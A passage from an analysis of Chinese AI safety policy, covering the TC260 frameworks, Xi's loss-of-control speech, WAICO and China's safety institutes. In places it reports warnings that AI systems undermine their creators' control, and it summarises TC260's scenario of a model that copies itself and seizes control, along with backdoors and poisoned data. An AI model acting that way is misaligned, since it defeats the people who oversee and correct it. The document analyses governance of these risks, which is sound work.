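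There is slightly more evidence about the Beijing meeting. Its organisers reported that senior Chinese officials met the scientists and "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* reproduces a press report that described the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". But expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, and the organisers had good reason to report it. The declaration that Chinese ministries backed four months later did not set any of the five red lines as a limit on AI systems, though it did cover people's use of AI for hacking.

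### The later conferences

The next WAIC, in July 2025, issued a 13-point plan that moved a little towards the scientists' position. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes risk assessments, emergency response, sharing information about threats and more research on how models work. It also encourages leading countries to build platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments, as the Venice statement had proposed. The plan still contains no thresholds or penalties. Concordia AI points out that the conference, not the central government, issued it, and that there is no public indication of who would carry it out.

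The scientists had met in Shanghai that same week, and their warnings had become more urgent. They said in a new statement that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed it, also met Chen Jining, the Politburo member who had released the 2024 declaration. The official account of that meeting does not record which dangers they discussed. At a fifth session, described in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the group warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

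Li Qiang had proposed a global AI cooperation body at the 2025 conference, and on 16 July 2026 Wang Yi signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. WAICO began with 29 founding members, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries soon joined and that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership.

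The declaration supports the UN as the main channel, but WAICO is an independent organisation, although its agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general attended the signing. WAICO also does not resemble the body proposed in Venice. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives its main aim as helping developing countries catch up in AI. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, is not a member, so WAICO could do little about their models even if its members wanted to.

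The same chair's statement called on the world's leading AI companies to conduct research prudently, put guardrails on large language models and deploy frontier models safely. Neither the 2024 declaration nor the 2025 plan had singled out frontier models in this way, though the statement was no more binding than either.

### What Xi meant by loss of control

Xi Jinping attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that is "always under human control". He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also objected to stretching national security too far in AI, a familiar complaint about the United States.

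Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this is Xi's first known warning about loss of control specifically in AI. He had used the term in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. She thinks it probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and sees his distinction between "inherent" and secondary risks as a further hint of this. But she doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

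The official English text keeps the old ambiguity of *anquan*, since Xi wants AI to be "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another. But the sentence on loss of control directly follows a remark about the staggering speed of AI progress. That makes Arcesati's reading more likely than one about foreign suppliers, although the sentence could also cover officials losing control over how people use the technology.

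Analysts also disagree about why Xi said it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group links the change to the progress of Chinese models, which makes their dangers more immediate and gives Beijing more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic. In Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), Sacks and Triolo thought that domestic reasons for Xi's appearance mattered as much as geopolitical ones. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more pre-release testing of models' capabilities and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Lu noted that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models when Xi spoke.

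## The Third Plenum's call for AI oversight and the TC260 framework

Eleven days after the Shanghai Declaration, the Communist Party's Central Committee opened its Third Plenum, the meeting that set China's reform programme up to 2029. The decision it adopted on 18 July 2024 contains half a sentence on AI safety, which Party and state bodies must carry out. In September the standards committee TC260 published a much longer, non-binding framework that lists loss of human control as a risk but offers almost no remedy for it.

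### Half a sentence in article 51

In the official English text of *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), the CPC Central Committee pledges that the Party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The pledge comes at the end of article 51, in a sentence that begins with strengthening cybersecurity. Article 51 is in the decision's section on national security, and the rest of it covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety and biosecurity.

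Article 40, on governing cyberspace, addresses generative AI separately. In it, the Committee promised better mechanisms for developing and managing the technology, alongside measures on online content, public opinion and the protection of minors. Article 8 lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote.

Concordia AI notes that the official translators chose "safety" for the clause in article 51, although translators of some earlier documents had used "security". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so the translation only hints at which meaning was intended. Sheehan translates the clause more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds closer to a regulator's job than the official wording.

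### What the Party meant

Because the clause appears alongside mentions of disasters and biological hazards, Sheehan concludes that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to public safety. He is confident that it did not mean chatbot content, because the decision deals with generative AI elsewhere.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, connects the clause to content control. Its analysis quotes the promise in article 40 to improve the management of generative AI and presents the new oversight system as part of that goal. It then uses the TC260 framework to suggest what the system might look like, and discusses politically harmful output at some length. This is the weaker reading of the text, because it doesn't mention that the promise and the oversight clause are in different parts of the decision. But it may be a fair guess about what would happen in practice,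 since CAC already ran an approval process for chatbots and agencies with a vague new task often start with the tools they have.

Official commentaries on the decision differ. The study guide is the most authoritative because Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited it. According to Ng, it emphasises forward-looking prevention and cites approvingly the EU's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. The mention of the summits supports Sheehan's interpretation, since the Bletchley and Seoul meetings were largely about frontier models and had little to do with policing political speech. Concordia AI says the guide also warns against sacrificing safety for development.

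Sheehan also describes an official explainer that mentions employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but none of the extreme risks. A later commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to addressing them, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models controllable. The newspaper is authoritative, but a commentary in it has less standing than a guide that Xi helped to edit.

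CAC head Zhuang Rongwen discussed the plenum with Xinhua on 12 August. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. His examples of misuse were leaked personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations, none of which resembles a disaster. The interview is better evidence of CAC's priorities than of what article 51 means, because Zhuang was explaining what the plenum meant for cyberspace governance, which is the subject of article 40. It therefore supports the China Media Project's view less than it appears to.

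The text and the study guide better support Sheehan's reading, but he probably separates public safety from content too firmly. In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to handling AI emergencies. Its most severe category includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. If officials regard such misinformation as an emergency, a clause about emergencies could cover content too.

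### Twenty-six risks

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, during a national cybersecurity week. Its stated purpose is to implement Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, so it was not formally a response to the plenum. The framework is guidance rather than a law or national standard, and the China Media Project calls it a roadmap or even a wishlist.

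The framework begins with 26 risks. Thirteen are inherent in the technology, such as decisions nobody can explain, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. The other thirteen arise from its use and range from fake content and cyberattacks to "cognitive warfare". *Anquan* covers so much that one of the inherent risks is that "certain countries" may cut off supplies of chips and software, an obvious reference to American export controls.

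After the risks, the framework sets out technical measures and then ten governance measures, which include labelling AI output, research on explaining AI decisions, emergency response and international cooperation. The last part contains four sets of guidelines, for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. A closing table matches every risk with measures, so readers can look up what TC260 wanted done about each one.

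The framework lists loss of control last among its 26 risks, under ethics. It describes a future AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. No other official Chinese document of the period described this risk so fully.

| Risk | Technical measures matched to it |
|---|---|
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Emergency controls for systems in key sectors |
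| AI disrupting the traditional social order | The same emergency controls, plus checks for discrimination |
| Misuse for weapons | Limits on the service; tracing what customers use it for |
| Data leakage | Keeping weapons-related data out of training; protecting personal and other important data |

The only technical measure against uncontrollable AI (4.2.4 b) applies to systems used in government, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety or health. A hospital might comply by ensuring that staff can switch off a diagnostic system and work without it. That would help if the hospital's own system failed, but not if a model had copied itself to servers elsewhere, which is the danger TC260 describes. The measure also depends on where a system is used rather than what it can do, so it would not cover a powerful model still in a laboratory.

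The framework contains more useful tools, but the table doesn't connect them to this risk. Research on explainability might help engineers notice that a model is working against them, but the table pairs it with ordinary faults in models and algorithms. It pairs incident reporting and emergency drills with backdoors, computing infrastructure and supply chains. Under the guidelines, developers should work on alignment, test models in sandboxes (closed-off environments) and make sure a commercial version can revert to an earlier one. The guidelines don't mention self-replication or the pursuit of power. TC260's clearest instruction to keep AI under human control is for users in key sectors, not the companies that train the models.

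TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework's table pairs this risk with section 4.2.2, which says providers should keep a service within a preset scope, remove features that people might abuse, and get better at tracing its end use. A separate rule (4.1.2 c) calls for developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training. The table lists that rule under data leakage and improper training data, but not under weapons.

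These measures apply before training and after release, but TC260 set no test of whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon. They also work badly for models whose weights (the files needed to run them) anyone can download, because the developer can't restrict the service or trace its users. Yet TC260 encourages open-source release elsewhere in the framework. Concordia AI judged that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks, which is right about loss of control but a little harsh about weapons.

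The most promising idea, in the first governance measure (5.1), is to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as those used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design to maintenance. A capability threshold could include models that the 2023 rules do not cover because the public cannot use them. But TC260 did not specify the threshold or how to measure capability. It also did not explain what would happen if a developer could not show that a system was safe, a question the scientists in Venice had tried to settle a few days earlier.

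### What became law

The framework's proposal for visible and hidden labels on AI output advanced fastest. On 14 September 2024, five days after the framework's release, CAC published draft rules for both kinds of label. The draft covered text, images, audio and video, and required platforms that distribute such material to help, for instance by adding warnings. CAC had required watermarks on AI-generated video since 2022, but the China Media Project found that companies had not followed the rule consistently and that some removed the marks for paying customers. The final labelling rules are binding and took effect on 1 September 2025. The labels show people where content came from, but do not affect what a model can do.

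The national AI law moved much more slowly. In May 2024 the State Council's annual plan still listed it as "under preparation". In July an official of the legislature suggested that China apply existing rules flexibly, try out policies locally and pass minor legislation where necessary. The China Media Project calls this approach "small incisions", which are easier to revise than a single law like the EU's AI Act. In January 2025 a Party conference on legal affairs again mentioned the need to fill gaps in the law on AI.

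Legal scholars also wrote influential draft laws, though none is a government bill. Ng describes two from 2024, one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. The academy's group published a third version in March 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, that version kept a licensing system for high-risk applications and added protection for whistleblowers, including those who report that a company has distorted its safety assessments.

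On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the official account called for systems for technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. This wording is more specific than the plenum's "oversight systems" and uses the language of disaster management, which fits Sheehan's reading of article 51. It is less clear that the Politburo was thinking about frontier models. The account does not mention generative or general AI, and Zheng Nanning, the scientist who lectured to the members, specialises in computer vision and has rarely discussed large models in public.

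TC260's emergency guide followed in September. It tells companies to set up response teams, monitor their models, run drills and notify regulators of significant incidents. The guide sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity. It does not include loss of control, even though TC260 had included standards on that subject in a draft list of future work in January. A company following the guide would have people ready to suspend a service quickly. That could be useful in a worse emergency, but those people would not have practised for a model that resists suspension.

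In October 2025, China revised its Cybersecurity Law and added an article on AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. This put AI safety into a national statute, but the article is in a chapter on what the state should support and promote. Concordia AI found that the article created no new obligations for developers, and saw the revision as part of a wider preference for adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

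### Institutes without inspectors

In August 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China created an AI safety institute, a government-backed body like those in Britain and the United States that test advanced models. Shanghai's city government had already set up an AI Safety and Governance Laboratory on 8 July, a week before the plenum. The laboratory was a partnership between a centre at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a local body that tests and certifies information security. Beijing's city government followed on 3 September with an institute led by Zeng Yi, who signed the Venice statement that month.

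The Beijing institute later published technical research, including work on how to stop users from tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. By January 2025, Concordia AI had found no news of activity by the Shanghai body.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a national organisation, was launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association is a network of existing organisations and that its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Several members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, test models themselves.

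The association itself did not test models or impose requirements on developers. Its main job was to represent China abroad, which gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to contact. To a lesser extent, it also advised the government. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions, although they believe the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks. Backing a network also let the government avoid choosing one institution over its rivals. By Sheehan's test, the association is a weak signal, because he was looking for a body with a role in evaluating frontier models.

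### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, the committee added "derivative" risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, as a third class and reorganised the guidelines around the stages of a system's life. It also introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the result as a move from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle.

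The grades depend on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The last criterion matters for loss of control because it could give a very capable model a high grade even if few people used it. How often that would happen depends on how the criteria are weighted, and TC260 was still inviting experts to work on a standard for grading AI applications. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models, which the measures of 2024 had handled poorly. The new version remained non-binding guidance.

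Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it under CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes, companies and CAC's own technical centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In 2024 TC260 treated uncontrollable AI as a future possibility, but in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), it writes that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what they can foresee and control. One of the five governing principles now covers trustworthy use and "preventing loss of control", which none of the principles in Version 1.0 did.

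The new version also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng explained that the appendix was added because what agents do online can now affect the physical world. The appendix brings the framework closer to how a real loss of control might begin, with a system that has tools and a task rather than the self-aware machine of the 2024 version.

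Version 3.0 is still not binding. Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge companies, and he thought firms that followed it would earn more trust from customers. This may put real pressure on companies to follow it. But TC260's chatbot guidance was backed by a binding regulation, and no comparable regulation requires a developer to show that its model will stay under control.

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an expert from one of the institutes that drafted version 3.0 described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's technical centre, said in the same article that China still lacked regular expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails in models. These problems are more familiar than a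 model escaping control, and should be easier to measure.
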